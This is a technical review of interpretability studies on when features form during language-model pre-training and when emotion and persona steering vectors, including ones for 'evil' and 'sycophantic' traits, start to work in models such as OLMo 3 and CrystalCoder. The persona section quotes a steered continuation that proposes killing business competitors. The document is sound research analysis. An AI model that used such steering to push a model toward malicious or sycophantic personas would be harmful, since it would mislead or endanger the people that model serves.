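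Ge and colleagues used simple rules to search for three kinds of feature in the larger model. Previous-token features, which respond to the token just before the current one, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features respond when a pair of tokens is repeated. If "Mary Smith" has already occurred, an induction feature becomes active on a later "Mary" and helps the model predict "Smith". Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did context-sensitive features, which stay active throughout long stretches of a particular kind of text. It makes sense that induction features came after previous-token features, because induction needs information about which token came before which.

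Whether complex features generally form later is less clear. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The test also measures when a feature peaks, which can be long after it first appears.

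### The two-phase account

The model's predictions improve rapidly before most emergent features form. Ge and colleagues propose that training begins with a statistical learning phase, in which the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and that a feature learning phase follows. To test this, they compared the model's predictions P with the frequencies Q in a sample of 10 million tokens:

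D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. It fell quickly to a low value early in training, both for the frequencies of single tokens and for the frequencies of tokens given the previous token. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest level a model could reach using only those frequencies.

The researchers also estimated how much of the activation space the features take up. The share of a dimension that belongs to feature i is

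D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular features of length 1 have a whole dimension each, and two identical ones have half a dimension each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In the small model it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues infer that the model compresses its initial features to make room for the emergent ones.

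The account fits the timing of both measurements, but neither shows that the model must finish learning token frequencies before features can form. The phases probably overlap, since features differed in how abruptly they emerged. The 70% figure depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The total was proportionally smaller in the larger model, which Ge and colleagues attribute to its dictionary having too few features.

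### Evidence that the model uses these features

A feature could be present at a checkpoint without affecting the output. To estimate its effect, Ge and colleagues calculated how a measure of task performance, m, responds to the feature's activity:

effect of feature i ≈ (f_i(x) − f_i(x′)) · ∂m/∂f_i

One task was choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". Here x is the original phrase, x′ is the same phrase with singular and plural swapped, and m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. The derivative gives the change in m for a small change in f_i. Multiplying it by the difference in f_i's activity between x and x′ estimates the change in m for the whole swap. Because m may not change linearly with f_i, the researchers averaged the derivative over ten points between the two inputs.

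In the small model, features for plural nouns contributed to this task first. Later features marked phrases such as "near the desk" and where those phrases end. Several of these later features were the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it did the task after it had begun to do it.

The researchers then ablated features (removed them from the activations). Removing a few tens of the top features badly disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few tens was usually enough to restore it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. The exception was a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features hurt performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

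This is evidence that the model uses these features, but it covers only grammar and copying in a small model. It doesn't show whether a concept such as anger has features that are sufficient to drive behaviour.

### Linguistic features in three models

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used far fewer checkpoints but connected them more closely to one task, subject-verb agreement. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about 1 billion weights. For each model, they looked for checkpoints where accuracy or the pattern of middle-layer activations changed sharply. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. The triplets used checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens for Pythia, 4, 33 and 3,048 billion for OLMo, and 6, 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM.

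Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The turning point at step 1,000 falls within that range, so the results of a behavioural test on a different model size are consistent with that date.

To compare a feature's strength at two checkpoints, the researchers first used the relative decoder norm:

RelDec = ‖d_2‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖)

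A value near 0 means the feature is present mainly at the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong at both, and a value near 1 means it is present mainly at the later one. For the feature with lengths 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, comparing the first and third checkpoints gives 1.0/1.1, or about 0.91, and comparing the second and third gives 1.0/1.8, or about 0.56.

Bayazit and colleagues also wanted to know when a feature matters for the task. They defined its indirect effect as the change in

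m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

when the feature's activity is set to zero. Suppose a checkpoint gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and ablating a feature makes both 0.4. Then m rises from about −1.1 to 0, so the effect is 1.1. They estimated these effects from derivatives, as Ge and colleagues did. Each checkpoint's share of the total, ignoring sign, is the relative indirect effect, or RelIE.

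They tested both scores by ablating the ten most important features for each grammar task, one at a time, and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. The rank correlation between score and actual damage, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.79 for RelDec and 0.95 for RelIE in Pythia, and 0.84 and 0.95 in OLMo. RelIE has an advantage in this test because it is an estimate of the damage, so the RelDec result is more informative for dating features. Decoder length was usually a fair guide to when a feature mattered, but for one task the correlation for Pythia's two earliest checkpoints was only 0.32.

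The table gives some of their examples. Each triple shows how a feature's effect on the task divides among the three checkpoints.

| Model | What the feature responds to | Share at each checkpoint | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | the ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | fades |
| Pythia | the noun "woman" | 0.55, 0.10, 0.34 | weakens, then partly returns |
| Pythia | nouns of several words, mainly in scientific text | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | matters only in the middle |
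| Pythia | prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | appears late |
| OLMo | plural nouns for people, such as job titles | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 | appears by the middle, then persists |
| BLOOM | main verbs in English | 0.78, 0.14, 0.07 | fades |
| BLOOM | words such as "who" and "que" in several languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | persists |

Early features tend to respond to particular words or word endings, and later ones to grammatical classes. In Pythia, much of this change came between 4 and 286 billion training tokens, when accuracy was almost flat, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed it. In BLOOM, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages.

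A share of zero doesn't show that a feature has disappeared. The noun feature in the third row could still be active at 286 billion tokens without affecting the choice of verb. The researchers also set average effects below 0.1 to zero before calculating the shares, which removes weak contributions. The feature descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of example texts. They wrote the descriptions without seeing the RelIE values, so knowing when a feature mattered could not influence how they described it.

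### Features split or missed

The number of features in a crosscoder's dictionary can change when a concept appears to form. Ge and colleagues found three features in their largest dictionary that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each appeared and vanished abruptly, and each covered a different period of training. When they searched dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features for similar directions, they found more of these features in the larger ones, but after step 2,000 almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint. The model seems to have represented repeated text continuously, while the crosscoder split that history into separate features.

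Anyone who looked only at the last of the three would date the concept far too late. Ge and colleagues say such splits are rare and mostly affect features that are active very often. Checking for them means searching the whole dictionary for similar directions before calling a feature new.

Other features may be missing altogether. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the triplet crosscoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The increase at 1 billion tokens is small partly because that checkpoint already predicts badly. The increase at 286 billion means that the crosscoder leaves out information the trained model uses, so failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

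The sparsity penalty can also remove a feature from a checkpoint where it is weakly present. For a single feature whose activity is 1 whenever it is active, the best decoder length under the basic loss is λ/2 less than the length that minimises reconstruction error alone. With λ = 0.2, lengths of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 shrink to 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. The penalty therefore tends to make a feature's onset look later and more abrupt.

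It is less clear how much the features depend on the random seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds, but the averaged reconstruction scores they report can't show whether the same features appeared each time. In Ge and colleagues' study, the extra seeds were for the language models rather than the crosscoders. Their results show that the overall pattern is repeatable, but not that a particular feature would reappear with the same onset in a second crosscoder.

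### Whether a shared dictionary imposes continuity

A crosscoder calculates a feature's activity from all the checkpoints together, so information from late checkpoints can affect what appears to be present in early ones. For a single feature that is either on or off, the decoder vector that best rebuilds the activations at a checkpoint without the penalty is m₊ − m₋, the mean activation over tokens where the feature is on minus the mean over tokens where it is off.

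Suppose the feature is active on angry sentences because the trained model represents anger. At step 0, words such as "furious" already make the difference of means greater than zero, so the crosscoder can give the anger feature some length before the model has learned anything. The probe check would not reveal this mistake because the probes had to predict the same shared activity.

A crosscoder could join unrelated features from different checkpoints under one feature number. This did not happen on a large scale in Ge and colleagues' results, because most emergent features had little length before step 1,000. They also argue that joining unrelated features would make reconstruction worse and leave features with no consistent meaning, which they did not find. The risk is greatest for features whose direction changes completely, because one feature number could then cover a particular word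 at first and a learned concept later. The repeated-text features show that a crosscoder can also split one continuing feature.

Training a separate dictionary at each checkpoint provides a check, since nothing in the training links one checkpoint to the next. Stecher and colleagues did this at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold during the first 1,000 steps. They also identified about 50 long-lasting features in each model, of which 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000. By then, these features' responses were close to their final pattern, but their directions still had to change substantially.

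That supports an early onset followed by slower settling, but several things weaken the evidence. A feature counted as long-lasting only if it was present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, so it had to appear by step 40,000. When the researchers required all six, every remaining feature necessarily dated from step 1,000. Each dictionary trained on at most about 256,000 tokens, compared with 800 million for the crosscoders in Ge and colleagues' study, so many of the apparent appearances and disappearances of features could be noise. Most of the long-lasting features were also not concepts that matter for safety. In the smaller model, removing the 19 that were hardest to interpret, many of them fragments of text encoding, raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 had almost no effect.

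### Following features by continued training

SAE-Track, a method from Xu and colleagues, is intermediate between training separate dictionaries and training a crosscoder. It trains a dictionary on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. Each feature keeps the same number throughout, but its direction and activity can change. In the main experiment, on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the first dictionary needed 300 million tokens of training, and the later ones needed 15 million or fewer.

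The researchers found features for single tokens at step 0, whereas features for broader concepts formed gradually. Early in training, one feature was active on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies, such as "prestigious law firm". This change is clearer evidence of a concept forming than a rise in decoder length, because the feature began to separate two meanings of one word.

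Starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's could make features look more continuous than they are. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the process in reverse, beginning with the final checkpoint, and got a similar overall picture. The forward order is thus unlikely to explain the result, but the reverse run also started each dictionary from a neighbouring one, so this reuse could still make features look more continuous.

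Their main measure of feature formation is less exposed to that problem because only the final dictionary affects which examples they compare. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint, and measured how similar the model's activations for those tokens were at every earlier checkpoint. They then subtracted the similarity of random tokens. Single-token features scored high from the start, as expected when the examples share a word. Concept features started with lower scores, most of which rose smoothly.

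Many features kept changing direction after the set of texts that activated them had stopped changing. Their directions became fully stable only late in training.

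## When a checkpoint can be steered with its own vector

Features in Pythia kept changing direction long after they appeared, so a steering vector taken from one checkpoint may fit another badly. Giving each checkpoint its own vector avoids this problem, but if steering fails, the cause could still be a poor vector or later layers that did not respond to it.

Late in training, it may matter little whether checkpoints share a steering vector or each have their own. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), steering the base version and three post-trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model produced essentially the same pattern of effects whether the versions shared a vector or each had its own. That result may not hold early in pre-training, when directions change fastest.

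### Emotions in CrystalCoder

She and colleagues tested CrystalCoder about every 7% of the training run. They had tuned each checkpoint on dialogues because the base checkpoints did not reply to what a user wrote. Given the message "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!", an untuned model began promoting a band's new album. The tuned model did reply to the user, but it thanked them for the compliment.

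It is unclear how much tuning the checkpoints received. The researchers describe it as one pass through a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the settings they list work out to only about half a million. Either way, tuning had little effect on what the model knew, raising accuracy on a set of science questions by at most 2.7 percentage points at any checkpoint.

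The concepts were anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. GPT-4 wrote 1,500 short scenarios, such as someone cutting in front of you in a queue. For each experiment, the researchers drew 256 pairs, each with one scenario for the target emotion and one for another. Every prompt named its emotion and ended with a phrase such as "The intensity of anger is:". The researchers computed the difference in activation after that phrase within each pair, and used the first principal component of these differences as the concept direction.

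They then scored test prompts as a probe does, separately at each layer l, and called the result the ID score, after their name for the whole procedure, the Intervention Detector:

I_l = h_l · v_l

Before pre-training was 48% complete, the scores for anger were low and looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, they exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers, and the high scores later spread to more layers.

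The researchers steered the model by adding the directions to the top ten of its 32 layers. ChatGPT rated the emotion in each reply on a scale where 10 was the intensity of a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully tuned final model. Anger steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through the run, when its effect rose sharply. The checkpoints are 7% of the run apart, so this figure could be off by several percentage points. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded weakly, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports the same timings.

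Steering toward anger worked only late in training, although the model could express anger in response to a prompt before then.

The order in which the emotions appear may partly reflect how strong a push each one needs. In the paper's sample replies from CrystalChat, the happiness vector with a multiplier of 40 had little effect when added to the last seven layers and an obvious effect when added to the last eleven. The samples under the anger heading, which are mislabeled "sadness", turn abusive when the vector is added to only the last seven layers. These are single replies, but if anger needs a smaller push even in the finished model, a fixed push would tend to make anger appear first during training too.

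### What the ID score can show

The ID score is hard to compare across checkpoints because it grows with the length of the activation. If the direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (3, 1), the score is 3. Doubling every activation doubles the score to 6 but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because texts with and without the concept are no easier to tell apart. A rise in the ID score could therefore come partly from longer activations.

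*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) independently reports that steering works better when the positive and negative activations are further apart. It finds this correlation across several model families and after controlling for major confounders. This makes the ID score a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't establish a value above which a checkpoint becomes steerable, and She and colleagues call their own measures heuristic.

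The noise before 48% could also come from the method used to find the direction. Early in training, the first principal component explained about as much of the variation as each of the next few, so there was little reason to single it out, but by the end it dominated. The average difference between two groups can be informative even when no component dominates.

Principal component analysis can also miss a difference that every pair shares, because the standard method subtracts the average first. Suppose four pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean, (2, 0), is the direction a researcher would want. Once it is subtracted, only the second number varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the mean. Randomly swapping the two members of each pair before taking their difference solves this. The shared part then changes sign from pair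 to pair and averages close to zero, so subtracting the average no longer removes it.

She and her colleagues do not describe such a step. However, their vectors worked late in training, and they report that difference-of-means directions can give similar ID scores. The choice of method is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though they did not compare how well the two kinds of vector steer.

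### Factual and commonsense questions

She and her colleagues also tried to raise accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA tests facts, the easy and challenge sets of ARC test commonsense reasoning, and RACE tests whether a model can find information in a passage. The team built each vector from questions paired with right and wrong answers.

Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones. The gain appeared about 65% of the way through pre-training for OpenBookQA, 90% for RACE, and 98–99% for the two ARC sets. Accuracy also improves during pre-training without steering. The researchers say this could account for the earlier improvements, and they claim only that steerability appears late.

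A comparison with the unsteered model at the same checkpoint removes the general improvement, but another confound remains. The measured change is

change in accuracy = benefit of the direction − damage from the push

Suppose that steering with the concept's vector at an early checkpoint raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, but the disturbance from adding any vector of that length lowers it by 5, so accuracy falls by 2 overall. If the disturbance lowers accuracy by only 1 point at a later checkpoint, the same vector raises accuracy by 2. Steering would then start to help because the model had become less sensitive to disturbance, even though its representation of the concept had not changed. The effect of the disturbance could be measured by steering with a control vector of the same length, but the study doesn't report this control.

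The vectors may also reflect differences in the prompts' wording. After a correct answer, the prompt asked for the probability that the statement was true, factual or correct. After an incorrect one, it asked for the probability that the statement was false, wrong or incorrect. The two groups therefore differed in the words just before the token that supplied the activations. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may not represent truthfulness or correctness.

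To predict when steering would work, they looked at the jump in ID score from one layer to the next:

ΔI_l = I_l − I_(l−1)

The largest jump came within three percentage points of the first useful steering for all four question sets. But the scores rise for most of the run, and in three of the sets steering first became useful at 90% of the run or later, so any measure that peaks near the end would have matched those three. Only OpenBookQA, with the jump at 63% of the run and useful steering at 65%, is a real test of the prediction.

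### Four personas in OLMo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four character traits in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model: evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. They did not tune the checkpoints, so they had to write prompts that a base model could continue as ordinary text.

Each prompt describes a character called Alex and then begins a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". One version of the description gives Alex the trait, and the other gives him its opposite. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations make 100 prompts for the trait and 100 for its opposite. The checkpoint continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the result from 0 to 100 on how well it shows the intended character and on coherence. Only texts that score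 above 50 on both are used to compute the difference of means.

The test of each vector used 20 new situations with no description of Alex and ten continuations for each situation. It measured how much the average trait score rose over that of the unsteered checkpoint. The steering strength was half the typical activation length in layer 16 for three of the traits, and 0.3 of the typical length in layer 20 for humour.

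No trait produced a vector at 4.2 or 8.4 billion tokens. At 12.6 billion, or about 0.22% of training, three of the four traits did. By 21 billion, steering had clearly changed some of the text. Asked to continue "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business", the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, while the steered model wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

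The date depends on whether one counts the first statistically significant effect or the first one that lasts. The table gives both dates and the size of the effect in points out of 100.

| Trait | First significant effect | Size there | Significant at every tested checkpoint from | Size at 5.93 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | 12.6 billion tokens | 16.9 | 12.6 billion | 32.0 |
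| Evil | 12.6 billion | 9.7 | 29 billion | 19.0 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion | 12.1 | 126 billion | 30.4 |
| Humorous | 29 billion | 2.0 | 3 trillion | 8.9 |

Figures from Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that steering for evil saturated slightly later than the date they give, about 12 billion tokens. The effect was 9.7 points at 12.6 billion tokens, 8.7 (not significant) at 21 billion, and 20.4 at 29 billion. After that it moved between about 10 and 20 points with no clear trend. Impoliteness kept getting easier to steer for much longer.

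Steering for sycophancy worked erratically. Four of the six checkpoints after the first success showed no significant effect, and the largest effect, 42 points, came at 415 billion tokens. Steering for humour barely worked. Its first significant result was a rise of only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance given 13 uncorrected tests at the 5% level.

A nonsignificant result doesn't mean that a vector stopped working, because each test covered only 20 situations. The measurements also vary. The effect for evil at the end of training was 11 points in one of the paper's experiments and 16 in another. Random and label-shuffled control vectors had effects near zero at the five checkpoints where the researchers tried them, so the early effects are unlikely to come just from disturbing the model.

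The early vectors may still be cruder than the trait names suggest. Text that scores high for evil at 21 billion tokens contains a lot of killing and maiming, so the vector may mainly favour violent words. Some of the early text that scored high for sycophancy may not show the trait either. In one example, which scored 79, Alex's clients are happy and love him, but he doesn't flatter anyone. The judge may have scored it high for its pleasant tone.

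### Why generated text gives only a latest possible date

This method can't find a vector until a checkpoint can generate coherent text. At 4.2 billion tokens, the texts for all four traits failed the coherence test, which left no examples to average. m₊ therefore could not be computed, even if the activations represented the traits. At 8.4 billion tokens, the texts for evil and humour were coherent but did not show the trait, and those for the other two traits were still incoherent.

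If t_r is when the model first represents a trait and t_v is when the method first yields a working vector, then

t_r ≤ t_v

The earliest checkpoint at which steering works sets an upper limit on when the representation formed, although the paper's limitations section calls it a "lower bound". If the steering effect at that checkpoint comes from the trait, the representation had formed by 12.6 billion tokens. It may already have existed at 8.4 billion tokens, where steering failed, because a model could distinguish a cruel character from a kind one in its activations without being able to continue the story in character.

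The share of generated texts that passed the filter generally rose during pre-training, but it did not track how strongly the vectors steered. Vectors from checkpoints where few texts passed could work as well as those from later checkpoints. So although the method requires a model that can act out the trait, that ability is a poor measure of how well the vector steers.

The story format affects how many texts pass. In the finished base model, 72% of generated pairs passed when the prompt described Alex, compared with 28% for short narratives and 14% for dialogues. The evil vectors from the three formats all steered the model, though their cosines with one another were below 0.5. A study that used only dialogues might have dated the trait to a later checkpoint because fewer early texts would have passed, but the researchers did not compare the formats across checkpoints.

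Extracting vectors from prepared texts would avoid the need for a fluent checkpoint, because a checkpoint can process a story even if it can't write one. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) takes emotion vectors from two fixed collections of stories, one written by Apertus and the other by a small Gemma model. Like probes, this approach would need an untrained baseline.

Scoring generated text would still require fluency. A researcher could instead prepare a malicious ending m and a kind ending k for each story and compute

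s = log p(m) − log p(k)

with and without the vector. A rise in s would show that steering made the malicious ending relatively more probable, even if the checkpoint could not yet write either one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not run this test, so the period before 12.6 billion tokens remains open.

### The Apertus replication

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, is already 1.4% of the way through training. At that checkpoint, steering had a significant effect on evil (10.9 points) and impoliteness (22.9 points). Sycophancy rose by 8.5 points, but the effect was not clearly significant until 630 billion tokens.

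The effect for evil reached 44 points by the second checkpoint, more than twice its highest value in the OLMo 3 base model, even though the push was smaller relative to the activations. The researchers also report that humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo 3, though their checkpoint-by-checkpoint results omit it. The humour result in OLMo 3 may therefore be due more to that model or its steering settings than to humour in general.

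Apertus can also be steered early in training, so early steering is not specific to OLMo 3 and its data. However, the first Apertus checkpoint comes too late to confirm that steering works by 12.6 billion tokens.

### The dates in tokens

She and colleagues give their dates as shares of the training run. Each step uses 2,112 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.3 million tokens. Since 15,000 steps are 7% of the run, the total is roughly 927 billion tokens. If there was an earlier training phase, its tokens would have to be added to the CrystalCoder figures below.

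| Model | Result | Share of run | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | first working vectors for three traits | 0.22% | 13 billion |
| OLMo 3 | evil reaches its later range | 0.5% | 29 billion |
| Apertus | evil and impolite already steerable at first checkpoint | 1.4% | 210 billion |
| CrystalCoder | end of the period when anger directions look like noise | 48% | about 445 billion |
| CrystalCoder | anger steering takes hold | 68% | about 630 billion |

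Anger becomes steerable in CrystalCoder about 300 times later than the first traits in OLMo 3 when measured as a share of the training run, and about 50 times later when measured in tokens. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the different lengths of the runs, but a large gap remains.

Within OLMo 3, the point at which steering starts to work varies even more widely if only lasting effects count. Steering first has a lasting effect at 13 billion tokens for impoliteness and at 3 trillion for humour, well after anger in CrystalCoder. So it makes little sense to give a single point in training at which a model becomes steerable.

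### Possible reasons for the gap

The two procedures differ at almost every step.

| | She and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | emotions, each contrasted with other emotions | traits, each contrasted with its opposite |
| Tuning before the test | brief, on dialogues | none for base checkpoints |
| Source of activations | last token of prepared prompts | tokens the checkpoint generates |
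| Direction | first principal component | difference of means |
| Where they steer | top ten layers | one layer, 16 or 20 |
| Strength | fixed multiplier | fraction of typical activation length |
| Judge's scale | 0–10, relative to the final chat model | 0–100 |

**Model and data.** CrystalCoder is a code model, so it may have seen less emotional text per token. The effect of its data is untested because neither team ran its procedure on the other's model, but there is some evidence against this explanation. She and colleagues found a similar pattern of ID scores in Amber, which trained mostly on web text. This suggests that their method tends to give late dates, though the comparison is incomplete because they report no steering dates for Amber. Model size is an unlikely cause, since all three models in the token comparison have 7 or 8 billion weights. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations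 in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that emotion vectors changed the output of models with as few as 124 million weights.

Anger and evil are different concepts, but what each is contrasted with may matter more. Anger is close to impoliteness, which the OLMo 3 study defines to include hostility and which was steerable at the first checkpoint tested. In the small models, the average cosine between emotion vectors was above 0.35, and even happiness and sadness did not point in opposite directions, so emotions seem to share part of their representation. Subtracting one emotion from another would cancel that part and leave a smaller difference to find than the one between a cruel character and a kind one. Contrasting angry text with calm text at each CrystalCoder checkpoint would test this.

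The steering strength, a fixed multiplier of 40, could have ruined the early output even with a good vector. If the typical activation length were 50 at first and 200 later, the push would shrink from 80% of that length to 20%. She and colleagues also pushed at ten layers, and those pushes accumulate because the residual stream is a running sum. Too strong a push could explain the early drop in accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but so could a noisy direction. They also report the strength inconsistently, giving a multiplier of 40 in the method section but writing in the limitations section that about 10 worked best for the Crystal models. They did not test a strength scaled to each checkpoint's activations.

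*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that some concepts in Gemma and OLMo were present in earlier layers, but steering worked only in late ones. This suggests the top ten layers were a sensible choice for CrystalCoder. But the best layers could change during training, and She and colleagues compared layers only in the finished chat model.

An activation taken after "The intensity of anger is:" comes from a model about to rate anger, whereas one averaged over malicious text comes from a model writing that text. The second seems more likely to contain whatever produces such text, so it could yield a useful steering vector earlier in pre-training. This difference in extraction seems to me a more promising explanation than the choice between principal components and means, because those two methods gave similar ID scores. Neither study tested it across checkpoints.

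Tuning a checkpoint on polite dialogues before steering it could make anger harder to produce. In OLMo 3, with each version steered by its own vector, the effect of steering towards impoliteness fell from 38 points in the final base model to 2.5 after the first stage of post-training, while the effect for evil doubled and the one for humour rose more than fourfold. Tuning can therefore raise or lower steerability. That post-training is much heavier than the tuning in the CrystalCoder study, where CrystalChat, which had the most tuning, gave the strongest anger effects. She and colleagues varied the learning rate of the tuning for the question sets and attribute the rise in ID scores to pre-training, with some contribution from tuning. They did not establish how tuning affected the point at which anger became steerable.

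**Judge and threshold.** The OLMo 3 and CrystalCoder studies scored steering on different scales. In the CrystalCoder study, a 10 means as angry as the final chat model's steered reply, and the researchers dated steerability by a sharp increase on the graph. In OLMo 3, the first success for evil was a rise of 9.7 points out of 100. Converted directly to a ten-point scale, that is about 1 point, which might look like no notable effect on the CrystalCoder graph. But it was 59% of evil's final effect of 16.5 points, so it would probably count as a success if scored relative to that final effect.

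The choice of judge model is the best-tested part of the OLMo 3 procedure. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced vectors whose cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.93. Human raters also agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about 91% of the time, but only on easy comparisons between texts it had scored below 20 and texts it had scored above 70. Neither check shows how the judge scores borderline text from an early checkpoint. No one has scored the outputs of both studies on the same scale.

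Running both procedures on the same OLMo 3 checkpoints would show how much of the gap comes from the method. A smaller first step would be to repeat the CrystalCoder steering with the existing anger vectors, scaling the strength to each checkpoint and comparing the results with those from a control vector of the same length.

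## Why a readable concept may not steer the model

Xun's probes in Pythia worked at step 1,000, but adding their directions to the activations still had no clear effect at the end of training. This seems to conflict with the persona vectors in OLMo 3, which steered the model at 12.6 billion tokens, equivalent to about step 6,000 in Pythia. However, persona vectors are differences of means, which can behave very differently from probe directions even when both come from the same texts.

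### How a direction can predict without steering

Suppose, as in the earlier two-number example, that the later layers use only the second number, but that both numbers now carry the concept. The first, x₁, and the second, x₂, each average +1 for angry texts and −1 for calm ones, so they are correlated. The noise in x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise in x₂ has one of 1.5, independently of each other. The margin between an angry next word and a calm one is

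s = x₂

A probe gives more weight to the less noisy number. The best weights are the difference of means divided by the noise variance, which is 2/0.25 = 8 for x₁ and 2/2.25 ≈ 0.89 for x₂. Scaled to length 1, these weights give the direction (0.99, 0.11). Its AUROC is 0.999, compared with 0.83 for the model's margin. But adding one unit along this direction raises the margin by only 0.11.

The difference of means is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. It is worse for reading anger, with an AUROC of 0.96, but better for steering, since a push of the same length raises the margin by 0.71, more than six times as much as the other direction does.

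Deleting x₁ would not change the margin. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed a property from a model's activations and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. They concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property is not correlated with the property's importance to the task.

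The example also shows how steering could start to work late in training. If the later layers start using both numbers, so that s = x₁ + x₂, while the activations and the probe stay the same, one unit along the probe direction raises the margin by 1.10 instead of 0.11.

### Three measures in Pythia

Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at step 1,000, at each doubling up to step 64,000, and at the final step, 143,000. The four families of tasks contrast answer formats, add distracting cues, set the answer against what the model would normally predict, and test interference from a related but wrong pattern. Each of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family had its own probe.

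Internal readability is the AUROC of the probe. Behavioural readability is the AUROC of the model's own margin

s(x) = z_t*(x) − max_(t≠t*) z_t(x)

where t* is the designated answer and z_t is the logit of token t, the score that the model converts into a probability. Causal efficacy measures steering. Xun adds the probe direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, with strength λ, and computes

e(λ) = mean of [s(x) with the edit − s(x) without it]

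z_e = (e − μ_null) / σ_null

where μ_null and σ_null are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random directions, added at the same layer with the same length. Xun treats a z_e between −2 and 2 as indistinguishable from a random edit.

Internal readability was at least 0.99 for every model size from step 1,000 onward. Behavioural readability began near chance and rose much later, as the table shows for the four sizes with complete results.

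| Model size | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 12 billion | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

These figures give little support to Xun's conclusion that larger models develop behavioural readability later. The 6.9-billion-parameter model is ahead of the 2.8-billion one at step 32,000, and the smallest of the four never catches up with the others.

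Steering had almost no effect. Xun combined the task families into one z_e for each model size and checkpoint, and 43 of these 48 values were between −2 and 2.

The near-perfect probes are harder to interpret, because the study has no untrained baseline and wording alone could explain some of their success. The reported scores are also hard to reconcile. Xun gives 0.982 as the lowest test AUROC, but also reports three probes whose development and test scores differed by more than 0.1. The minimum may refer to averages over task families.

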